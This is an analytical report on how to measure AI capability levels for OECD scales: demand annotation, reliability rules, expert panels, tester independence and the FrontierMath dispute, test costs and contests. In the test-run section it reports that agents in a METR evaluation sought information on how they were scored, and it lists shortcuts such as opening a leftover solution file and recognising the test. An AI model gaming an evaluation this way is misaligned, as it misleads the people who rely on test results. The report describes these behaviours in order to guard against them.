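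The theory doesn't supply levels either, so someone still has to sort the questions by the written level descriptions and decide how well a system must do on each group.

### Demand annotation

*General Scales* bases difficulty on written guides instead of test results. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 guides, each with descriptions and three example tasks for every level from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven guides cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Both factors can make a question harder without demanding more of any ability. For example, ten simple sums give more chances for error than one but require no better arithmetic.

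The method then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.
2. The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions.
3. For each scale and level, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher. This reduces the risk of blaming poor logic for a failure that came from missing knowledge.
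4. They fitted a curve to each model's success rates and read off its ability at the 50% point.

The result doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either.

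The ratings also showed that many benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning. This would explain some of the contradictory claims about whether AI can reason.

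A good ability profile should also predict results on new questions. The researchers trained a simple program to predict, from the demand ratings alone, whether a model would answer a question correctly. They measured the accuracy of its predictions by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. They compared the program with, among others, a language model trained on the full text of the questions.

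| What the program had to predict | AUC from demand ratings | AUC from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | Much lower than on familiar tasks |

The advantage on unfamiliar material is the most important result, because a test for a capability level is useful only if it helps predict performance on tasks outside the test. The decline from 0.84 to 0.75 shows that predictions for unfamiliar material are still far from perfect. The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 2025 version of the study gives these models AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar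 tasks, so the 88% may be an AUC rather than the share of correct predictions.

The method is weakest at the upper levels, where the OECD most needs tests. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyses ADeLe results for 21 models and finds that the best had passed level 5 on every scale. No question is rated above 5, however, so these scores come from extending the curves beyond the data. The questions are also text-only, and the models had no tools. The post points out that a failure can still count against the wrong ability. If a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in physics, a model with no knowledge of physics will fail it, and the method will count this as a weakness in mathematics.

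A score of 5 on an ADeLe scale is also not equivalent to level 5 on an OECD scale, because the two scales describe their levels differently. To use the method for the OECD's levels, a programme would have to write new guides from the OECD's descriptions and check that people could apply them consistently.

### Tying demand levels to the human population

ADeLe's levels would be easier to interpret if each one matched a known share of people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to achieve this with the formula

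level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would succeed)

If the base B is 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore asked language models to estimate the world's success rate on each question from the results of known groups, such as school pupils. They checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, they were wrong by 12 to 16. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The models' adjustments therefore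 seem to have made the TIMSS estimates worse, which is a poor sign for using the method to estimate results for the whole world.

The study is more useful as a warning about comparing scales. It estimates a base of about 6.7 for metacognition and 32 for task length, so at level 3 about one person in 300 would succeed on the first scale and one in 33,000 on the second. Even if these figures are rough, the same level on two scales clearly need not mean an equal achievement.

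### Matching abilities to workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied demand annotation to jobs. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated 19,535 benchmark questions on 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded others. They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems with a version of item response theory:

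chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(α + m)))

For each ability, the margin is the system's capability minus the question's demand. The term m combines these margins, giving extra weight to the weakest because strength in one ability can't always make up for weakness in another. The constant α sets the overall scale.

Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. It recovered each system's relative strengths well. Its estimates of overall ability had a correlation of 0.98 with the true values when all the systems shared one α, but only 0.12 when each system had its own. In this kind of model, a single system's results can show that it is better at language than at planning but not how good it is at either, so a programme has to put all systems on a common scale to assign them levels.

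To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six fields. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. The researchers then averaged each AI system's abilities, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport. The order of the systems hardly changed between activities, because employees gave most weight to planning, memory and language for almost every activity.

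These scores can help an employer decide which system to try first, but they don't show whether any system can do the job, because the employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the work demanded. Reading is important both for sorting post and for checking contracts, but checking contracts takes much more reading ability. The OECD's exposure measure avoids this problem by giving each occupation a required level, although that level is partly a judgement.

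The results also provide little evidence about the upper levels. After the merging, no question had a demand of 5 on any ability and few reached 4, partly because the researchers averaged the ratings, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. Social cognition was among the systems' strongest abilities, but the test consisted of written questions, so this doesn't justify raising the OECD's rating for social interaction.

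### A rule for "consistently and reliably"

The OECD requires a system to show the abilities at a level "consistently and reliably" but gives no number. A programme could require a success rate above 90% and ask for strong evidence of it. A system that succeeds in 57 of 60 trials has a rate of 95%, but it might have been lucky. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is

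(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. The system passes if this lower end is above 90%.

| Successes | Observed rate | Lower end of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 35 | 100% | 90.1% | Pass |
| 57 of 60 | 95% | 86.3% | Fail |
| 59 of 60 | 98.3% | 91.1% | Pass |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0% | Pass |

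The rule makes false passes rare. With 200 trials, a system whose true rate is exactly 90% passes only about 2% of the time. But good systems can fail if the test is too short. A system with a true rate of 95% has a 19% chance of passing with 60 trials, a 70% chance with 200 and a 97% chance with 400. If a level consists of three separate claims, as in the museum test, a system with a true rate of 95% on each has about a 34% chance of passing all three with 200 trials per claim and 91% with 400, assuming the results are independent.

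That many trials are affordable for software but not for most robots. The invented dishwasher test required 48 successful loads out of 60, and the lower end of the interval for that result is only 68%. A programme could accept a lower standard for physical tests, but it should then publish the interval and not call the two standards equivalent.

A system can also have a high average score and still be inconsistent. If it has a 90% chance of success on each run, it will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To do so 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% per run.

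Two systems with the same average score can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. Suppose one always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other ten, while another has a 90% chance of success on every task. If each task is run eight times, the first system completes 90 tasks on all eight runs, and the second completes about 43. An employer could learn which tasks not to give the first system but would have to check everything the second one did. A programme should therefore repeat each task and publish both the average score and the share of tasks that a system completes every time.

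Repeated runs of a task don't count as extra trials for the interval. Eight runs on each of 25 tasks give 200 results, but a system that can't do a task will probably fail all eight runs of it. The number of trials in the formula should therefore be 25, the number of different tasks, with one run of each chosen in advance.

A fixed 90% threshold can also be unfair to AI. In *HumanVQA*, people got 81% of the image questions right under the best conditions, so an average person would fail it. If competent people often fail a task, the programme should remove it or set the threshold by the human success rate. A 90% threshold makes most sense for tasks that competent people almost always complete, such as noticing that a form has no signature.

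### Expert judgement where no test exists

None of these rules helps with a level that has no test. The OECD first used expert ratings of AI in its pilot study on the Survey of Adult Skills. The foreword to its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* says the pilot showed that AI already outperformed most adults on basic information-processing tasks. The method doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the adults' results came from taking the test and the AI results came from expert ratings.

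In the 2021/22 round, the experts broadly agreed about literacy but were divided over numeracy. Some had in mind a program built for particular questions, while others imagined one system that could handle the whole test. This kind of disagreement comes from different readings of the question rather than different views of AI, so clearer instructions can reduce it. Experts should know whether they are rating a single system, what tools and budget it has, and how often it must succeed.

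The OECD planned to recruit its monthly panel during 2025 and launch it in 2026. The panel is modelled on the Chicago panel, whose members say how strongly they agree with a short statement and how confident they are. The university publishes each member's answer.

This works only if the statements are specific. Experts can each interpret "AI has reached level 4 in manipulation" differently, but they have much less room to disagree about the meaning of "An existing robot could unload an unfamiliar dishwasher without a mistake in nine out of ten attempts." Experts should first answer alone, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others, then read one another's reasons and answer again. The human raters in the ADeLe study settled their differences in a similar way.

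The programme should publish the spread of answers as well as the average. If half the panel thinks there is a 90% chance that AI has reached a level and the other half thinks 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if everyone answered 50%. When the panel is split like this, the experts may know about different systems or understand the level differently, and a test would be especially valuable.

Even experts who agree can be wrong, so the panel should regularly rate some levels for which test results are about to appear. The programme can then compute a Brier score for each expert and give more weight to the more accurate ones. These scores will be less informative for the hardest levels, because someone who predicts exam scores well may know little about robots or conversation. The programme should therefore state whether each published level comes from a test or from the panel, and replace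 the panel's estimate with a test result as soon as one exists.

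## Who runs the tests, and what makes the results independent

AI developers often choose and run the tests of their own models, decide whether to publish the results, and report the scores when they announce a new model. A score of 90% means little under these conditions because, even if it is accurate, the company may have chosen tests that suit its model and left out its worse attempts.

### What developers choose to report

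*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers all 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. Someone comparing models from two developers will often find few tests that both report.

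In 36 cases, a developer scored its model on a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. A developer may know best what needs testing, but it also knows what its model does well. Developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench tests programming, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others called it a test of reasoning or of "cost-efficient intelligence".

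Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, so developers publish more than these counts include. But most of the public sees only the announcement.

Selective reporting can also distort a leaderboard run by an outside organisation. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons instead of half.

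Picking the best of ten versions is ordinary product development if the versions really differ, but every measured score also contains some luck. Suppose ten versions are identical and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports gains on the real site too, even from identical or nearly identical models. Testing the chosen version again on fresh votes would remove this upward bias, and publishing all ten scores would show how many versions the company had tried.

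### Six conditions and the FrontierMath dispute

A tester can be independent in some ways but not others, so it helps to split independence into conditions an outsider can check. The table applies six of them to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024.

| Condition | What an outsider should find | FrontierMath in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
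| Who pays | A public list of funders and amounts | OpenAI, whose support became public only on 20 December 2024 |
| Who holds the tasks and answers | The tester alone | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| Who runs the system | The tester | OpenAI, for the score it had announced |
| Who chooses the version and elicitation | The tester, under rules that apply to every system | OpenAI |
| Who may publish | The tester, without the developer's consent | Epoch AI, though it had needed permission to name its funder |
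| Who can appeal | Developers, task writers and critics, to someone other than the tester | A contractor complained on a public forum |

The dispute began after OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models (Fortune, 2025). In January a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who worked on the problems had not known who was paying. The contractor believed that most of them had expected the problems to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the benchmark.

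Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the solutions to all but 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI would keep those 50 solutions to itself. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results. It was also allowed to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, without naming the company, but had told only some of them.

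Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied to the post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters answered that OpenAI could still run the benchmark on many trial versions of a model and keep the training methods that scored best, while its rivals could not. Besiroglu also cited the held-out problems as a safeguard, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said that the held-out set was still in development and that nobody had yet verified o3's score independently. The mathematician believed the score was legitimate, and the complaint offered no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

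In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and found a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The two results may have come from different sets of problems, 180 in one case and 290 in the other, according to Epoch AI, quoted in BusinessGhana, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false. ARC Prize also said that every released version of o3 used less computing than the one it had tested before the release. The announced score therefore described a system that customers couldn't use. But OpenAI's funding didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing an unflattering result, which suggests that the right to publish can matter more than the source of the funding.

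The held-out problems later allowed a direct check of whether having the solutions gave OpenAI's model an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it didn't have. On the hardest tier, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the check could easily miss a real advantage of ten percentage points. The main set has only about 53 held-out solutions, so chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 15 points. A programme that relies on held-out tasks needs enough of them to detect the kind of advantage it is checking for.

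Epoch AI has since improved its disclosure. The benchmark's page now states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a later benchmark of unsolved problems, which was funded by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to that benchmark, but promises to grant access uniformly and give no one exclusive rights. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donors and amounts, including $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and shows that the organisation depends heavily on philanthropy.

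### Four working models

The organisations that already test or audit AI have solved different parts of the problem.

| Model | What it provides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AITE | Sequestered tests of AI models | Publishes the results of all submitted systems | Voluntary, with three narrow tests so far |
| ARC Prize Verified | Official scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks | Public rules on donors, conflicts of interest and deadlines | Sends hidden tasks to developers' servers |
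| Government AI institutes | Tests of advanced models and shared guidance | Public funding and unusual access | Depend on developers' cooperation |
| AVERI's assurance levels | A scale for how far to trust an audit | States how much the auditor took on trust | Contains no tests of ability |

In sequestered testing, the tester keeps the data hidden and runs each system in an environment it controls. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme uses this approach. In a road map published on 24 July, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models do on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST acts as the neutral party between them and treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that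 isn't secret.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, in which models receive text and images and answer in text. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in human DNA, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. NIST posts the results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that entered them, so if a company entered ten versions of a model, readers would see all ten scores.

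AITE is very new. It started with results from a single example model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on other tasks. None of the three tests covers a missing level on the OECD's scales, but a new programme could borrow the arrangement. It could even join as a data provider and let NIST run any of the programme's tests that need only text and images. That would require an extra rule barring data providers from entering a model in a test that uses their own data, since they have already seen it.

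ARC Prize can't sequester its tasks in the same way, because the leading commercial models run on their developers' computers and the foundation has to send its hidden games there to test them. The policy for ARC Prize Verified, its programme of official scores, requires developers to agree not to retain this data, but ARC Prize admits that some tasks may leak over time and calls the set "semi-private". It keeps a more restricted set for its competition. It also monitors the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks, since a change can be a sign of leakage.

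AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, so the foundation has a policy with rules that outsiders can partly check. It names all its donors, and staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about that company's results. The foundation publishes each result within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Three outside academics review the policy, but not the individual results.

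ARC Prize officially tests a commercial service only if it earns more than $10 million a month. It reasons that companies with many customers have less incentive to tune a model to one benchmark. That may be true, but a programme that wants to identify the best system of any type can't exclude companies because of their size.

Government institutes sometimes get access that other testers lack. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute ran models without safeguards on simulated company networks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which institutes and agencies from nine countries and the European Union cooperate, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside testers, in July 2026. The guidance is practical and detailed, but it covers only tests that a computer can score. It leaves out studies with human participants and work that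 needs expert graders, and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. Many of the missing levels need these kinds of tests.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, has proposed four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A testing programme could label its scores in a similar way to show readers how much each one depends on trusting the developer. The lowest label would apply when the developer ran the test and supplied the logs, a higher one when the tester ran the model through the developer's server, and the highest when the tester ran the model on its own computers.

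### Who decides how to run the system

Even a tester with secret tasks and no conflicts of interest has to make choices about elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget used to bring out a system's best performance. In July 2026, OpenAI complained about one such choice in ARC-AGI-3, whose official harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The complaint was fair because OpenAI uses the missing settings in its own products, so the low score was a poor guide to what customers would get.

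Leaving the choice to developers would create the opposite problem. A company could spend months tuning its system to a test, and a rival with less money or interest would look worse for that reason alone. The Network treats grading and prompting as separate questions, though testers often combine them. Testers should always grade the outputs of different systems by the same criteria. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the test's purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may greatly understate what another can do.

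Testers must not tune prompts on the tasks that produce the official score. As a starting point, the Network suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. In a 200-task test, this would leave only 40 to 60 tasks for the official score. That is too few for a strict reliability rule, under which a good system would usually fail a 60-task test by bad luck. A programme that writes its own test should produce about 50 extra tasks for tuning and keep all 200 for the score.

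Publishing results for both a common harness and the developer's own settings is fair to all sides if the programme caps the cost of each. ARC Prize has reported both kinds since September 2026, but news reports can still leave out the labels. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced the 99.9% score near the top of its launch page, and many reports compared it with the 7.8% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, still far above the older model. A programme could reduce the confusion by putting the two kinds of result in separate tables and always naming the harness beside each score.

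The disagreement over the harness also shows why a programme needs an appeals process. ARC Prize's policy describes how the foundation investigates developers who break its rules, but has no procedure for developers who think the foundation has made a mistake. OpenAI could make its case in a widely read post, but a small company or university group would have had much less chance of being heard.

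### What the OECD would add and lack

Member governments would pay for an OECD programme, so it wouldn't need money from developers. The OECD also has a record of publishing results that embarrass its own funders. Germany's poor results in the first PISA tests, for example, set off years of argument about its schools. Few AI testers have shown that they can withstand such pressure from their funders.

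The OECD has less to offer in running the tests. It can't order a company to give it access, and it has no established laboratory for testing AI systems. Its members decide by consensus, which takes time, and some of them have AI companies that they want to see succeed. China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, is not a member, but this matters less than it seems because anyone can download those models and test them without permission.

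Public bodies also have little experience writing AI benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the people who wrote the benchmarks in their collection worked for governments, compared with 43.9% in industry.

It would make sense for the OECD to decide which levels need tests, commission the tasks, set the rules and publish the results, while national bodies such as NIST run the systems. Seven of the ten members of the network of government institutes are OECD countries, so many of the necessary contacts already exist. To stop any country from favouring its own companies, two institutes from different countries could each run a sample of the same tasks on the same system.

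Another weakness of a voluntary programme is that companies are most likely to volunteer when they expect to do well. The OECD could publish the names of companies that decline. It could also test their models through the services ordinary customers use, where the terms allow it, and label those results accordingly.

### One test run, from agreement to report

Suppose a company agrees to let a programme run the invented museum test on its new assistant. The work could go as follows.

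1. **Access agreement.** The contract names the exact version of the model and states whether its safeguards are on. It forbids the company to store the tasks or train on them. The programme may publish the result whatever it is, and the company gets ten working days to point out factual errors but has no veto.
2. **Plan.** Before it receives access, the programme fixes the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the pass mark. It also drafts the report with blanks for the results. The Network recommends this step, which researchers call preregistration, because it stops testers from changing the rules once they have seen the scores.
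3. **Sealed environment.** The assistant gets a fictional email account and rulebook but no internet connection. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had sought information on how they were scored, so the answer key and the scoring program must sit on a separate machine that the assistant can't reach.
4. **Elicitation.** Testers try several prompts and settings on the 50 tuning tasks, including those the company recommends. They record every attempt and the reason for the final choice.
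5. **Trial run.** A few tasks show whether the logs and the scoring work. The testers also run a public benchmark and compare the result with the company's own figure. A large shortfall may mean that the server is delivering a compressed or badly configured version of the model.
6. **Official run.** The assistant attempts each of the 200 tasks five times. The programme saves every input, output and action, together with the version of the model, the settings and the code.
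7. **Review of the logs.** People read the failures and a sample of the successes. They look for refusals, misunderstood instructions, signs that the assistant had recognised the test, and shortcuts such as opening a solution file that someone left behind. A language model can search the remaining logs, provided that people have checked its accuracy on a sample.
8. **Report.** The programme sends the company its results, deals with any appeal and publishes within 30 days. The report gives the score, its margin of error, the harness, the cost and who paid.

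Keeping the tasks secret makes it hard for a company to appeal its score. The company needs to see where its system went wrong, but the logs contain the tasks. The programme could show the company the logs from the tuning tasks and let an outside reviewer, bound by a confidentiality agreement, examine those from the official runs. If the reviewer finds a mistake, the programme should repeat the affected runs and publish both results with an explanation.

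Reviewers are also useful for checking the tasks themselves, since outsiders can't report errors in questions they have never seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that an update in June 2026, more than a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, dealt with errors in 42% of its problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of the problems. A programme should therefore pay specialists who took no part in writing a test to look for its mistakes before the first official run.

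### What a round of testing costs

If ten systems attempt 200 tasks five times each, the programme has to pay for 10,000 runs, which cost $50,000 at $5 per run. The other items in this invented budget total $370,000.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Official runs | 200 tasks × 5 runs × 10 systems × $5 | $50,000 |
| Elicitation | 50 tasks × 6 settings × 10 systems × $5 | $15,000 |
| Writing the tasks | 250 tasks × $500 | $125,000 |
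| Human baseline | 200 tasks × 3 people × 1 hour × $50 | $30,000 |
| Expert grading | 10,000 results × 15 minutes × $80 an hour | $200,000 |
| Total | | $420,000 |

The $500 per task is within the range that FrontierMath seems to have paid, based on job advertisements cited by a commenter on the LessWrong post, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. The table leaves out permanent staff salaries, outside reviewers and the second set of runs that a common harness would require.

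Grading is the largest cost and the easiest to reduce. If experts grade only one run of each task and a computer scores the rest, grading falls from $200,000 to $40,000 and the total falls to $260,000. This works only for tasks with a clear right answer, and the programme has to check the computer's scores against the experts' on the runs both have graded.

The price per run is the least certain figure, because agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its hidden games with two harnesses and six reasoning settings, and the 12 runs cost about $358,500. Each run cost between $17,332 and $49,791, although the foundation's policy limits runs to $10,000 each. If the foundation made an exception, it should say so in the policy, because applying a cost limit to only some models affects the comparison. At ARC-AGI-3's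 price of roughly $340 per game, the 10,000 runs in the invented budget would cost $3.4 million.

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs of each task, but such prices tempt testers to run each task only once, which is ARC Prize's rule. A programme can save money by testing in two stages. First, all ten systems attempt each of the 200 tasks once, which takes 2,000 runs and costs $10,000. The programme then drops any system that scores below 70%, since one with a true success rate of 90% would almost never score that low on 200 tasks. If four systems remain, running each task four more times costs $16,000. The total is $26,000 instead of $50,000, and every system that might pass still gets five runs per task.

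Developers may offer free computing, and ARC Prize accepts it on the condition that the developer gains no influence. In the invented budget, the runs and the elicitation are only about 15% of the total, so a programme could refuse such gifts at little cost. If each run cost $340, it could hardly afford to refuse them. Asking all developers for the same discount, or having them pay into a common fund that a separate body manages, would then be better than accepting free computing only from the companies that offer it.

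## Competitions that build tests and competitions that solve them

A testing programme can hold a contest with prizes for new tests of an ability that no test yet measures, or for AI systems that do well on a test it already owns. A contest for test writers is a cheap way to collect ideas, but someone still has to check whether the winning tests are any good. A contest for system builders produces scores that readers can easily mistake for a measurement of the best AI.

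### The DeepMind and Kaggle hackathon

In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, asked the public to write tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April. Entrants could build their tests on Kaggle's Community Benchmarks platform and try them on a range of leading models. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries on each ability and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. The results were due on 1 June.

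The 14 prizes are good value. Together they cost 1.6 times the $125,000 that our invented budget set aside for writing the tasks of just one test, the museum test. The price is low partly because entrants who win nothing work for free.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize for executive functions. One of its two creators explains it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon a half-built farm. In the battle games, each side has three creatures, and the player must discover by trial which types beat which. In one version, these matchups reverse in the middle of the game.

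The games are deliberately easy, because a loss in a game that required great skill could have many causes. Each game has one clearly correct strategy, so a player who misses it has probably failed to plan, remember or adapt. In one farm game, Claude Haiku wrote that its decision to build had been a critical mistake, then concluded "I must finish what I started" and went on building. It had noticed the problem but did not act on it. The museum test's first claim, that a system notices when its method has stopped working and changes it, combines these two steps. Turn Bench suggests that testers should record them separately.

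Turn Bench has eight versions of its games with 100 scenarios each. At 20 turns per game, one model has to make about 16,000 moves, and the record it must reread grows with every turn. To save money, the program ends a farm game with a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, because the creator had found that models that switched correctly nearly always went on to win. This shortcut is sensible, but it means the farm games measure whether a model switches strategy, not whether it has the patience to carry out the new one.

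There is still little evidence that the test is valid. The human baseline consists of five people, whereas DeepMind's own protocol specifies a large representative sample. All five found the battle games trivial. The creator also concedes that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and that its results are not known to be stable when the prompt changes.

Another reason for caution is that the games' creator tried many designs before arriving at ones that some leading models played surprisingly badly. Any entrant who can run models while writing a test is likely to do the same, because a test that every model passes won't impress a jury. Tests chosen because models fail them can make AI look weaker than it is, just as picking the best of ten versions of a model makes the model look stronger. Organisers could correct for this by judging each entry on models the entrant had no chance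 to try.

The creator had first worked on metacognition, and the post describes a test of it that a programme could use. Testers let a model bet on its answers instead of asking how confident it is. For example, a right answer might win $1, a wrong one might lose $4, and declining to answer might neither win nor lose anything. To maximize its expected winnings, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, because at exactly 80% the expected gain (0.8 × $1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × $4). By varying the stakes, testers can find how confident the model is when it acts, which may differ from the confidence it states. The method assumes that the model neither seeks nor avoids risk.

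*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes another entry on executive functions, in which models assign employees to shifts. The entry scores each answer from 0 to 100 against the best possible schedule, which a conventional program computes. The schedules range from 105 to 3,360 slots. The models averaged 81.5 on small schedules and 28.6 on large ones.

| Model | Average | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
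| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 came second on average but was the weakest of these four on large schedules, so tasks of graded difficulty are useful. An assistant that can run code could call the same conventional program and get a perfect schedule, so the entry tests planning only when the model has no tools.

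A month is long enough to invent a test like these but not to validate it. A programme should therefore treat winning entries as prototypes and pay the prize money in stages, for example half when the jury chooses the winners and the rest once an independent group has added control tasks and tested a few hundred people.

### Three years of ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the best-documented contest for AI systems. Its entrants write programs to solve the ARC puzzles or, since 2026, to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The figures below come from ARC Prize (2024), the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Faisal (for the 2026 figures), and the foundation's own tests of systems outside the contest.

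| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |
| Best contest score | 55.5% | 24.0% | 91.25% and 72.56% |
| Best score outside the contest | 53.6% | 54% | 95.8% and 100% |

The score fell in 2025 because the organisers switched to harder puzzles. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen raised the record on those puzzles from 24% to 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. It had won a small trial contest in 2025 with 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The two scores are not directly comparable because the trial used only three hidden games.

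### What the rules guard against

From 2019 until 2024, the organisers scored entries on the same 100 hidden tasks. ARC Prize warned that about 10,000 submissions might have led teams to fit their programs to those tasks. This can happen even if nobody sees the tasks, because a team can keep every change that raises its score, including changes that raised it by luck. If a team entered 100 versions of a program, each with a 24% chance of solving any given task, the best version would score about 34% on average on a set of 120 tasks.

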